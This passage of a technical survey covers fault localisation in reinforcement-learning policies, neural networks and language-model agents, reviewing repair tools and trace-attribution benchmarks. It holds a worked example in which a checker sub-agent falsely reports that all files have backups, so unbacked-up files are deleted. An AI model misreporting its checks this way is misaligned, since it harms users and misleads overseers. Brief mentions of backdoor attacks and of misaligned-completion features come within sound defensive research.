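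### A policy graph and a search for missed violations

If the surrogate has no violation, there is nothing to replay, so the check cannot reveal violations that the surrogate misses. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine a surrogate with a search that runs the real policy:

1. Group similar states from recorded runs and describe each group in words, such as "left of the risk area". Connect the groups with arrows for the policy's moves, with probabilities estimated from the recordings.
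2. Train a second model, the *risk critic*, to predict how much harm will follow from a state and action. Mark a group unsafe if its predicted risk is too high.
3. Use Storm to check whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without entering an unsafe group. If not, Storm returns a path through the graph.
4. If Storm finds no violation, start the real policy from the recorded states with the highest risk. When it reaches familiar states, alter them slightly to push the search towards situations that the recordings cover poorly.

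In Navigation2, a task in which an agent must reach a goal without entering a danger zone, one counterexample passes through three groups. The agent moves north-east from the start to a group described as "near the start or left to risk area", then east into the danger zone. This path is much easier to understand than a list of coordinates, but the middle group covers two places, so the path locates the bad decision only roughly.

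Le and colleagues treat a violation in the graph as proof that the policy is unsafe. Their results make this doubtful, since the graph preserved the policy's action in only 83% of groups in Navigation2, 51% in a maze and 37% in a simulated insulin-dosing task. A path can also join moves from different runs that the agent could never make in sequence. Replaying Storm's path on the policy would catch both errors, but their method does not do this. Replay is harder here than in Synthify because the path does not specify an exact starting state. An engineer would have to try several states from the first group, and one failed attempt would not rule the violation out.

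Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 in the maze and 86 in Navigation2, so the graph missed many possible failures. These counts may be too high, because the published algorithm records a violation whenever the risk critic's prediction passes a threshold, even if no accident has occurred. The agent may also never be able to reach some of the altered states.

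The researchers then added a *shield*, which hands control to a safer policy when the predicted risk is high. Storm found no violations in the shielded agent's graph, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in Navigation2, so the graph alone would have given the false impression that the shield had solved the problem.

### Rules for failing episodes

The surrogate in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, whose method is called STARLA, predicts which episodes will fail instead of copying the agent's decisions. It works in three stages:

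1. Group states for which the network gives every action nearly the same value.
2. Generate failing episodes by altering recorded ones and by joining the beginning of one to the end of another at states from the same group. Replay the results on the agent and discard those it does not reproduce.
3. Train a decision tree to separate failing episodes from successful ones according to which groups of states appear in them. Each path through the tree that ends in "failing" gives a rule.

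Because the groups come from the network's own values, the states in a group usually lead to the same action. This reduces the fidelity problem but makes the groups harder to interpret. The researchers interpret a group by looking at the typical positions, speeds and angles of its states.

Group size also matters, because groups that are too small seldom recur and groups that are too large mix safe situations with dangerous ones. In CartPole, a preliminary model that predicted failures was 63% accurate with 195,073 groups, 97% accurate with 1,035, and 77% accurate with four.

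The final rules had a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.90% in CartPole, and 96.25% and 93% in Mountain Car. These figures are probably too high. All the failing episodes came from STARLA's search and all the successful ones came from ordinary random runs, so the tree may have partly learned to recognise episodes produced by the search. Many of the generated episodes may also share long sections, which would make it easier to classify one after training on another.

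The replay is also less strict than Synthify's. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the generated episode, the method shows it the state from that episode instead of the real one and lets it choose again. The researchers justify this by noting that the two states are usually similar and that real sensors are imperfect. But a fault confirmed this way may depend on the agent having seen the wrong state.

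### What a confirmed rule identifies

Even a surrogate with low overall fidelity can be useful if it is accurate where the fault lies. Suppose a tree for the cart's network has a leaf with the rule "hold speed if d is from 3 to 5 and v is 3". We can run the network in all three states and see whether it holds speed. If a leaf covers too many states to check, we can take a random sample. If the network takes the leaf's action in all 299 of 299 randomly chosen states, we can be 95% confident that it acts differently in no more than 1% of the states the leaf covers.

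The leaf may be hard to find in a large tree. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 leaves per drone when each path has up to 15 tests, and about 4,200 when each has up to 20. A whole tree of this size would be hard to read, but an engineer could still follow the path to a single decision.

A confirmed leaf identifies the situations in which the network makes the bad decision, but not the part of the network that produces it. Changing "hold" to "brake" in the leaf repairs the tree but not the network. The engineer could replace the network with the repaired tree, as in VIPER, or add a guard that brakes whenever the cart is in one of the three states. The guard would remove all three faults without changing the network.

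Retraining on states from the leaf would change the network itself, but the engineer could not choose which weights change or be sure that the network's correct decisions in other states would stay correct. To repair the network more precisely, the engineer would need to find the neurons or weights that make it hold speed in the leaf's states, and the surrogate contains no information about them.

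## Neurons, weights and internal features

A neural network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by *weights*, adds them up, and passes on a value computed from the total. In a policy, the last layer gives every action a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. An engineer who knows that the cart's network holds speed at (4, 3) can look up every number that went into that decision, but it is hard to work out which of them is at fault.

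### Why blame does not carry over from rules

When the cart follows a list of rules, only one rule fires at each step, whereas in a network nearly every weight has some effect on every decision. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out that a wrong decision can result from all the neurons together, but that blaming them all is unlikely to help with a repair.

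A very small network is enough to show the difficulties. The four neurons below make the same decisions as the rules R1, R2 and R3. Each neuron has the value 1 when on and 0 when off. The "brake" neuron also gets a fixed input of 0.5.

| Neuron | On when | Weight for accelerate | Weight for hold | Weight for brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | d is at least 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N2 | d is at least 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
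| N3 | d is at least 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| N4 | v is 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (4, 3), N1, N2 and N4 are on. "Hold" scores 2, "brake" 0.5 and "accelerate" 0, so the cart holds speed. The simplest way to look for the cause is *ablation*, which means setting a neuron to 0 and seeing whether the decision changes. Ablating either N1 or N2 alone leaves "hold" with a score of 1, so the cart still holds speed. N3 is already off, and N4 has no influence. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore finds no cause, because either N1 or N2 is enough to make the cart hold speed.

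Ablating both neurons makes the cart brake, but they are also needed for correct decisions. They make the cart hold speed in twelve states, and only three of those decisions are faults. Without them, the cart brakes in all twelve and stops well short of the wall. This is the same as making R2 always brake. In a larger network, the functions that share a neuron may be unrelated.

N4 is the only neuron that responds to speed. If its weight for "brake" were 1.6 instead of 0, the cart would brake in the three faulty states and act as before everywhere else. The best place to repair this network is therefore a weight that, being 0, had no influence on the fault.

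### Suspicious neurons

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, were the first to apply fault localisation from software testing to neurons, by their own account. Their method has three stages:

1. Run the network on a test set. For each neuron between the input and output layers, count how often it was active and inactive when the network was right and when it was wrong.
2. Turn the counts into a suspiciousness score, using Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula called D*, and select the highest-scoring neurons.
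3. Take images that the network classifies correctly, and change their pixels slightly in the direction that makes the selected neurons more active.

The last stage also tests whether the selected neurons are badly trained. If they are, images altered to excite them should fool the network more often than images altered to excite random neurons. The researchers tried this on six image classifiers with between 18,680 and 1,250,858 parameters. In the smallest, which recognises handwritten digits, exciting ten suspicious neurons reduced accuracy on the altered images to 13%, compared with 87% for ten random neurons. The results were weaker for networks that classify photographs. In the largest of these, exciting ten neurons selected with Tarantula reduced accuracy to a little over 60%, but accuracy was 88% with Ochiai and 91% with random neurons. D* was no better than random selection on photographs.

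This shows that exciting the suspicious neurons can cause new errors, but not that those neurons caused the errors in the test set. Testing that would have required changing the neurons on images the network got wrong and checking whether its answers improved. The experiments also used only single images, so no decision affected the next.

If we treat the cart network's decision in each of the 44 non-crash states as a test and the three faults as failures, Tarantula gives N4 a score of 0.84, N1 and N2 0.59 each, and N3 0. The method picks up N1 and N2 because it counts when neurons are active and ignores their effect. For the same reason, it ranks N4 first, although N4 had no effect on any decision.

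Eniser and colleagues select a group of neurons because they think identifying a single defective neuron "has limited value" when the output combines the effects of many.

### Choosing which weights to change

Repair tools localise faults for a practical reason, since even a small network has thousands of weights and searching for better values for all of them is too expensive. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a tool called Arachne that considers only the weights leading into the output layer. It measures two things for each weight on the inputs that the network gets wrong:

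- The *gradient* is how quickly the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly.
- The *forward impact* is the weight multiplied by the value of the neuron it comes from, which is what the weight currently adds to the output.

For the cart at (4, 3), N1's weight for "hold" has a forward impact of 1. N4's weight for "brake" has a forward impact of 0, but raising it would help, so it has a large gradient. N3 is off, so its weights score 0 on both measures. Arachne first selects the weights with the largest gradients. It drops any of these for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. It then tries many sets of new values for the remaining weights and moves towards those that correct the wrong answers while preserving 200 answers that were right.

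The researchers stopped training three image classifiers early so that there would be enough mistakes to repair. They then made 30 attempts per classifier to correct one misclassified image. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Classifier | Arachne's choice of weights | Largest gradient only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 63% | 33% | 0% |
| Photographs | 37% | 23% | 0% |

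The comparison probably favours Arachne. The two simpler methods were given one weight per image to correct, and there was only one image, whereas Arachne could keep several of its 20 candidates. Some of its advantage may therefore come from changing more weights rather than choosing better ones.

Arachne was at least consistent in the weights it selected. The researchers made 30 attempts to stop the photograph classifier from mistaking cats for dogs, each with a new sample of five images. Across these attempts, Arachne made about 163 selections from the more than 40,000 weights in the last layer, but selected only 86 different weights. Random selection would have produced almost no repeats. Still, this consistency does not prove that the selected weights caused the error. Sohn and colleagues note that nobody can compile a benchmark of the causes of a network's misbehaviour, because programmers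 do not introduce those causes themselves.

Arachne's repairs were also more focused than retraining. For one common error on the photographs, retraining corrected 75% of the target images and Arachne corrected 44%. However, in 80% of attempts Arachne corrected at least one image without spoiling any of the 200 right answers, compared with 20% for retraining.

### Causal effects of neurons

Sun and colleagues' tool, CARE, considers every neuron between the input and output layers. It measures a neuron's *average causal effect*, which for a neuron x that is either on or off is

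ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)].

Here y is the output of interest, E is the average over inputs, and do(x = 1) means that the analyst sets x to 1 regardless of what the network computed. CARE ranks the neurons by this effect, selects the top 10%, and searches for better weights for them. It stops when the network satisfies the specification or when the search no longer makes progress. It rejects the repair if accuracy has fallen too far.

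Sun and colleagues prefer this measure to gradients. The difference is that CARE tests large changes to the neuron, which can reveal an effect that a very small change would not. They describe gradients as based on statistical correlation, which seems wrong because a gradient is the exact effect of a very small change.

The result also depends on what y measures. If y is the score for "hold" at (4, 3), N1 and N2 each have an effect of 1, so CARE would rank them equally. If y is whether the cart holds speed, each has an effect of 0, just as in ablation. Using the score as y can therefore reveal redundant neurons that using the final decision would miss. But if N1 and N2 fed into a later neuron that turned on whenever at least one of them was on, changing one would not affect the score either.

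In Sun and colleagues' experiments, CARE reduced the violation rate of networks with safety specifications to below 1%. It also reduced the success rate of *backdoor* attacks, in which a hidden trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong answer, from over 98% to below 1%. These rates are per input, so failures would accumulate over the many decisions a policy makes in a run. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, a 2025 review, describes a later tool, CCBR, that looks for faulty neurons by tracing counterfactuals through the network.

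### Using a verifier to choose neurons

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) proposes using verification results to choose which neurons to repair, as well as to find the violation. It measures each neuron's contribution to the violation by the gradient of the output. But gradients can miss neurons that are switched off. In a typical network, a neuron outputs its total input if that total is positive and 0 otherwise, so a small change to a negative total doesn't affect the network's output.

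*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) avoids this by using the straight lines with which a verifier approximates each neuron. Suppose a neuron's total can be anything from −1 to 3. The verifier bounds its output from above by a line that rises from 0 to 3 over that range, with a slope of 0.75. If the total is −0.5, the neuron's output and gradient are both 0, but the line still has a slope of 0.75, so the verifier can detect that the neuron could affect the output elsewhere in the range.

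The line also introduces an error. At an input of −0.5, its value is 0.375, while the true output is 0. Such errors can add up to a spurious counterexample, and the method uses the errors to find the neurons most responsible for it. It therefore localises a fault in the verifier's approximation, not in the policy.

*VeRe Verification Guided Synthesis for Repairing Deep Neural Networks* uses linear approximations to choose which neurons to repair. According to its abstract, the tool repaired all 36 networks that violated safety specifications, and the repairs carried over to 99.87% of other cases on average. It also reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38%, while performance dropped by 0.9%.

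Using a verifier to choose neurons does not guarantee that the repaired network is safe. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish repair based on fault localisation, which offers no such guarantee, from *provable repair*, which guarantees that every input in a given region produces an allowed output. For the cart, the region could be the three faulty states and the allowed output "brake". An analysis of faults in the run must first identify these as the states in which the cart has to brake. The guarantee then covers only those three decisions, not the rest of the run.

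### Repairing a policy over whole runs

A classifier's mistake is easy to recognise because each image has a correct label. A policy's actions have no such labels, since whether an action is safe depends on what follows. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose training a second model, a *safety critic*, to predict the outcome. It estimates

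V(s) = min over steps t of c(s_t),

where s_t is the state t steps after s and c is a number that is negative only in forbidden states. If c is the cart's distance from the wall, V(10, 0) is −1 because the cart crashes, and V(8, 0) is 0 because it stops just in time. The repair works as follows:

1. Find starting states that lead to a violation, using a verifier or a search.
2. Adjust the critic until it gives all of these states a negative value.
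3. Adjust the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the critic's value for these states at 0 or above.
4. Run the policy from these states. If any run still ends in a violation, return to step 2. Otherwise, return to step 1 and look for new ones.

The critic avoids simulating a whole run after every small adjustment. But once it has been trained on the repaired policy, it may no longer reflect what was wrong with the original one, and the policy could then return to its original weights. Boetius and Leue suggest preventing this by keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. Even so, the process may never end. If it does end and step 1 used a verifier that finds every violation, the policy is safe. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

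Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta tested a related method on tasks with many steps in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*. They searched for starting conditions that made a trained policy fail, then located the first state in each failing run where the policy's action broke the specification. They trained a separate policy from the states before that point and adjusted the original policy towards the separate policy's actions. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or a few thousand weights.

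For a simulated two-legged robot, the search found about 41 failing runs in the original policy and none after 20,000 further training steps. A policy trained from scratch on both the ordinary runs and the failures took 8 million steps and still failed 41 times. The results for a swinging pendulum are less clear, because the text reports no remaining failures in any task but the results table lists 89 for the repaired pendulum policy. A search can also miss failures, and Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, extends the approach to several agents acting together.

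Both methods find states from which the policy fails and then allow training to change any part of the network, without identifying a faulty neuron or weight.

### Pruning the network and checking it again

A model checker can test the effect of a neuron or weight on the whole policy. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) presents VERINTER, a method that first computes the exact probability of an event, such as a collision, under the original policy. It then *prunes* the network by setting some weights to 0, builds a new model of all the states the pruned policy can reach, and recomputes the probability. The difference between the two probabilities is the effect of the pruned weights over complete runs.

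Pruning all the weights that lead from one input shows how much the policy depends on that input. In Avoidance, a collision-avoidance task, removing one coordinate reduced the probability of avoiding a collision for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. In Freeway, where the agent crosses a road, removing one input reduced the probability of crossing from 0.99 to 0.98. In a taxi task, the probability of completing two jobs stayed at 1 after the passenger's x-coordinate was removed.

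Gross and Spieker infer that an input has no influence on safety if removing it makes no difference, but another input may supply the same information. For example, if the taxi's possible pick-up points all have different y-coordinates, the policy could work without the x-coordinate but not without both coordinates.

These experiments looked for weights that keep a policy safe. Fault localisation instead requires finding weights whose removal makes a violation less likely. The method can find these too. Pruning about 42% of the taxi network's first layer slightly increased the probability of completing two jobs.

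The result can still be misleading. If we prune N3 from the cart's network, the cart never accelerates from rest, and a model checker reports that it can no longer crash from (10, 0). N3 therefore seems responsible for the crash, even though it was off when the cart made its faulty decision. As with the rules, the specification would also have to require the cart to approach the wall, so that staying still would not satisfy it.

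### Neurons that are active together

Checking the policy again for every possible ablation takes a long time, so it helps to know where to start. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for important neurons without removing any:

1. Use a model checker to list the states that the policy can reach and that are relevant to a specification it satisfies.
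2. Run the network on each of these states and record the value of every neuron.
3. Draw a graph with a node for each neuron, and label the link between two neurons with the correlation of their values.
4. Rank the neurons with PageRank, a formula for ranking web pages. It gives a neuron a high score if it has strong links to other neurons with high scores. A second algorithm divides the graph into groups of closely linked neurons.

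In the taxi task, the researchers compared the 12 states relevant to completing one job with the 206 relevant to completing two. The top-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two, but the groups of linked neurons were about 97% the same. When the researchers pruned the highest-ranked inputs to check the ranking, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, and that of completing one job fell from 1 to 0.

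This is reasonable evidence that the method finds inputs the policy needs, though it would be stronger if the researchers had also pruned low-ranked inputs for comparison. They did not prune any neurons inside the network, so the result is not evidence about those. Twelve states are also very few for estimating correlations. The policy for a second task, a cleaning robot, has four hidden layers of 512 neurons, which makes about 2.1 million pairs of neurons. If the neurons were unrelated, about 100,000 of these pairs would still show a correlation of at least 0.58, positive or negative, across 12 independent states.

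The method also examines policies that satisfy a specification, so it does not yet localise faults. It accepts any labelling of states, so an engineer could adapt it by comparing the graph for faulty decisions with the graph for correct ones. Gross and Spieker made a similar comparison when they split the taxi's 206 states into the 22 where the choice of action mattered most and the other 184. The two sets produced different rankings but largely the same groups.

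### Copying values from another input

Setting a neuron to 0 may put the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so a change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. *Activation patching* instead replaces the neuron's value with the one it has on another input. Researchers have used it on language models and game-playing agents. It takes three runs of the network:

1. Run the network on an input where it makes the bad decision.
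2. Run it on a similar input where it makes a good decision, and store the neurons' values.
3. Run it on the first input again, but replace one neuron's value with the stored one and see whether the decision changes.

For the cart, we could use (4, 3) as the first input and (2, 3), where it brakes, as the second. N1 and N2 are both off at (2, 3). Copying N1's value from that run into the run at (4, 3) turns N1 off, but N2 stays on and the cart still holds speed. Patching in this direction therefore has the same problem as ablation.

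Patching in the opposite direction avoids this problem. If we start at (2, 3) and copy in N1's value from (4, 3), "hold" scores 1 and "brake" 0.5, so the cart holds speed. The same happens with N2. Each neuron is therefore enough to cause the decision, though neither is necessary. It is worth testing both directions, because when a decision needs two neurons to be on, turning either one off reveals its role but turning only one on does not.

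When patching a policy, the engineer must also decide how long the patch lasts. If we turn off N1 and N2 only at (4, 3), the cart brakes once and then stops safely under its original rules. This applies the but-for test to neurons instead of actions. Leaving them off for the whole run gives the same result, because they affect no other decision in that run. But if they also stay off when the cart starts from distance 8, it brakes at (5, 2), where it should hold speed, and stops well short of the wall. A patch that corrects one decision can therefore do harm in other runs if it is made permanent.

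### Features spread across many neurons

A neuron may not be the right component to test. In large networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while a single concept may involve many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It learns to describe the values h of a whole layer as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

h ≈ b + Σ over i of f_i · d_i

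Here b is a constant, d_i is a pattern across the layer's neurons, and f_i is how strongly that pattern is present. Training favours descriptions in which most of the f_i are 0. Researchers call the patterns *latents* or features, and interpret each one by looking at the inputs on which it is strong.

*Latent attribution* estimates how much each feature contributed to an output y:

attribution of feature i = f_i · (d_i · ∇y)

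The gradient ∇y measures how y responds to a small change in each neuron of the layer, so the term in brackets is the effect of adding a little more of feature i. For a language model, y can be the difference between the log-probabilities of a bad answer and a good one. Late in 2025, OpenAI researchers used latent attribution to look for features that cause *misaligned completions*, which are answers that go against what the model's developers intended.

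The calculation is fast because one gradient provides the attributions for all the features. When y is the cart's score for "hold" minus its score for "brake", N1 and N2 each receive an attribution of 1, so the method finds both redundant neurons. N3 and N4 receive 0, although the suspiciousness score had ranked N4 first.

This works well here because the scores are simple sums. In a deep network, the gradient describes only small changes, and removing a feature entirely may have a different effect. The engineer therefore has to remove or strengthen the highest-ranked features and check whether the output changes. The autoencoder is also a kind of surrogate, since its sum only approximates the layer's values. If the cause lies in the part of those values it fails to reproduce, no feature will reveal it.

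A completion is a single response to a prompt, whereas an agent that uses tools receives new information after each action. A feature that affects an early action may no longer be active when the violation occurs. Attributing the last action to features would then explain how the model took that action, but not why it was in a position to take it.

### Testing sets of neurons

Ablation can find redundant causes if it removes several neurons at once. N1 and N2 would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, like the votes of the three networks. Finding such pairs in a larger network takes a lot of computation. A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. If each test took 1,325 seconds, as the model check for Avoidance did, testing every neuron separately would take about 15 days and testing every pair about 21 years.

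Testing can take fewer steps if we ablate a large group of neurons first and divide it into smaller groups only if the behaviour changes. This can fail when a division separates two redundant neurons, because ablating either half alone then has no effect. In that case, the search has to test combinations of neurons from both halves. Ablating half of a network also usually disrupts everything it does, so a change in one decision reveals little about the location of the fault.

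Another way is to ablate random sets of neurons and estimate each neuron's average effect, as Pouget and colleagues did with decisions. Some sets will include both N1 and N2, so their joint effect will affect the averages. An engineer could also use a co-activation graph to choose which sets to try, starting with pairs like N1 and N2, which are always on in the same states and so have a correlation of 1. But correlated neurons may have different functions, and neurons that have the same function in one state may not be correlated across all states.

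CARE avoids most of this search by changing the 10% of neurons it ranks highest together. If N1 and N2 rank equally, it is likely to select both. But the set may contain many neurons unrelated to the fault, and a successful repair does not show which ones mattered.

Even an exhaustive search can only find sets of neurons whose removal changes the behaviour, but a fault may come from something the network fails to use. In the cart's network, no ablation makes the cart brake in the three faulty states while leaving its other decisions unchanged. N1, N2 and N3 respond only to distance, so removing them cannot separate speed 3 from lower speeds. The repair requires giving N4 more influence, which a search by removal would not find.

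## Steps and components in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act on its surroundings. The model writes text, which may include tool calls, such as a web search or a command to delete a file. The program carries out these calls and returns the results to the model as text. Attribution to internal features can help explain a single response, but a run may contain dozens of responses, and outsiders cannot inspect the internals of proprietary models. Most researchers therefore work with the trace, the record of the run, and look for the step that went wrong and the part of the agent that took it.

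Language-model agents lack much of what the earlier methods relied on. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the state of such an agent as all the text it has written and read so far, so states hardly ever recur. Nobody can list every possible result of a web search, so the safe region can't be computed. The model also chooses its words partly at random. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a real defect, chance or the environment. Repeating the run may be unsafe because some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

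The components of a language-model agent include the model, the instructions in its prompt, its tools, its memory of earlier sessions and often several *sub-agents*, each with its own instructions and job. A false note saved to memory may lead to a violation weeks later, and the trace of the failing run then does not contain the original mistake.

### The decisive step

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a shared folder, and the specification is "never delete a file that has no backup". The agent has three sub-agents: a planner, a checker and a worker.

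| Step | Sub-agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the checker whether the 40 oldest files have backups |
| 2 | Checker | Calls the backup tool, which lists 38 of the files |
| 3 | Checker | Reports that all 40 files have backups |
| 4 | Planner | Tells the worker to delete all 40 |
| 5 | Worker | Deletes them, including the two without backups |
| 6 | Planner | Tells the user that the folder is clear |

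Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the *decisive step* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 when run τ fails and 0 when it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive step is the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. In the example it is step 3, because the planner would presumably have spared the two files if the checker had reported that their backups were missing.

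The fault, in the sense of leaving the safe region, is step 5. Until then, the agent could still have kept the two files, for instance by reading the tool's list again. But the worker had received only the planner's order, so an engineer who wants to know why the deletion happened would start with the checker. Locating the fault is still useful, because a worker that looked for backups itself would have prevented the violation whatever the planner and checker did.

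The definition does not specify what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions also become correct, whereas Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent continue by itself in *ReCast*. If the cart continues under its own rules, the decisive step is the acceleration at (7, 2), the earliest but-for cause. If an ideal driver takes over, changing any of the first four decisions prevents the crash, so the decisive step depends on which of those decisions count as mistakes. If only leaving the safe region counts, the decisive step is the fault at (4, 3).

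In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the "first unrecoverable failure". Their annotators mark the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. They do not have to prove that it could not have recovered, even though the term suggests a fault. In the folder example, the marked failure is step 3 again.

Some runs have no decisive step. If an agent copies two wrong numbers into a sum, correcting either one alone still gives a wrong answer. People who label traces still have to pick one step in such runs.

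### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark used to evaluate most later methods. It contains 184 traces of failed attempts to answer questions that require web searches, files or calculations. An algorithm designed the agents for 126 of these traces, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible sub-agent and the decisive step in each trace.

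The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to find the labelled step. The model could read the whole trace at once, judge the steps one by one until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the trace that contained the mistake. The table gives the results, as percentages, for GPT-4o when it was not given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Sub-agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Sub-agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
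|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On short traces, all three methods found the exact step of the decisive error less often than random choice would. Giving the step-by-step method the correct answer to the task raised its accuracy to 25.5%. Reading the whole trace at once worked best for identifying the responsible sub-agent, probably because that requires a view of the whole conversation. The diagnoses were more useful when combined across Magentic-One's traces, where every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often.

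Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of short traces and 36% of long ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 46% and 39%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short and 28 long traces, so the two models' results on long traces probably differ by a single trace. The choice of traces can't explain so large an improvement over GPT-4o, but even the best of these models misses the step in most long traces.

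### Labels from replays and injected faults

Labelling by hand is slow, so *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates it. For a failed run, a language model given the correct answer goes through the steps from the beginning. At each one, it proposes a small correction that does not give away the whole solution, and the agent continues from there. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label.

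The second method starts from successful runs. It corrupts one action, lets the agent continue, and labels that step as the cause if the run then fails. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled traces from six agent systems.

The published procedure replays each correction only once, so it can mislabel the decisive step when runs depend on chance. Suppose the agent would succeed in one of five reruns even without a useful correction, and the decisive step is step 6. The procedure tries the five earlier steps first, and the probability that at least one of those replays succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In that case, it would label an earlier step as decisive. Repeating each replay would reduce this error but require more runs.

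The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labels. On Who&When, without access to the correct answers, it found the exact step in 37.3% of short traces and 20.7% of long ones. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 38.8% and 19.0%, and the difference on the long traces is one trace out of 58. This shows that a small trained model can match a much larger general one, but not that it is better. The diagnoses also seem useful in practice. When the researchers gave them to three agent systems before another attempt, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

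### Checking a trace against rules

When the specification is precise, a program can check the trace directly. The folder rule becomes "whenever a step deletes a file, an earlier tool result has confirmed a backup of that file". The program reads the trace once, keeps a list of confirmed backups, and checks each deletion against it. It needs no model of the environment because it checks only what happened in this run.

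This program reports step 5, two steps after the decisive one. To catch the mistake at step 3, it would need another rule, such as "any report about backups agrees with the latest tool result". The step at which a rule breaks also depends on the rule's form. If the rule is "the agent eventually unlocks every file it locks", a recorded run can break it only at the end, however early the mistake occurred.

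AgentRx generates such rules automatically:

1. Convert the log to a standard format.
2. Have a language model write constraints based on the tool descriptions and any policy document, then add more at each step based on the run so far.
3. Check each constraint wherever its condition applies, such as "this step calls the delete tool". Code checks simple facts, and a language model checks the rest.
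4. Record every violation with its evidence. A judge model then reads the trace and this record and chooses the step that explains the failure.

In one example, a shopping assistant tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a constraint that counts the options in the tool's response, and the count does not match 11.

The judge can disregard violations, and it often needs to because an early failure may be harmless. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 traces from Magentic-One, about seven per trace. In one trace, the agent switched from its web browser to its file reader and so recovered from the step that Who&When labels as decisive. It failed later because it made up a file path.

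A violation can also be a symptom of something the constraints missed. In another trace, the planner based its plan on a PDF download that had not happened. A content filter blocked the agent at step 51, and AgentRx attributed the failure to the block. The first broken constraint in the record may therefore come before or after the decisive step.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed traces that they had labelled themselves. The table shows how often a GPT-5 judge found the exact step when it was given the recorded violations and when it was not.

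| Source of traces | Typical length in steps | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, online shopping tasks | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed traces from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The violations helped most on τ-bench, the only one of the three main sources with a written policy from which to derive constraints. They made little difference on Flash and Magentic-One. The paper's headline improvement of 75% is larger because AgentRx is measured against an adapted version of Who&When's prompting method.

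### Following an error through the run

A list of violations does not show which ones led to others. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, address this by linking the steps in a graph:

1. Connect each tool request to its result and each instruction to the step that carries it out.
2. Connect steps that use earlier content, such as a calculation that uses a retrieved number.
3. List suspicious steps, then trace where their content came from and whether later steps used, amplified or corrected it.
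4. Compare the candidates. For each one, a language model judges whether a better action was available and whether it would have led to success.

For the folder trace, the graph would link steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. The tool returns a correct list at step 2, but the report at step 3 is wrong, so the error began at step 3. For long traces, the method reads one segment in full and summaries of the others. It never reruns the agent, so its answer to the but-for question is an informed guess.

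Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods on all 184 traces in Who&When, using the same language model for every method. The table shows most of the results with GLM-5.2. ErrorProbe works backwards from visible symptoms, and CockpitHAT combines the outputs of several model analysts.

| Method | Sub-agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
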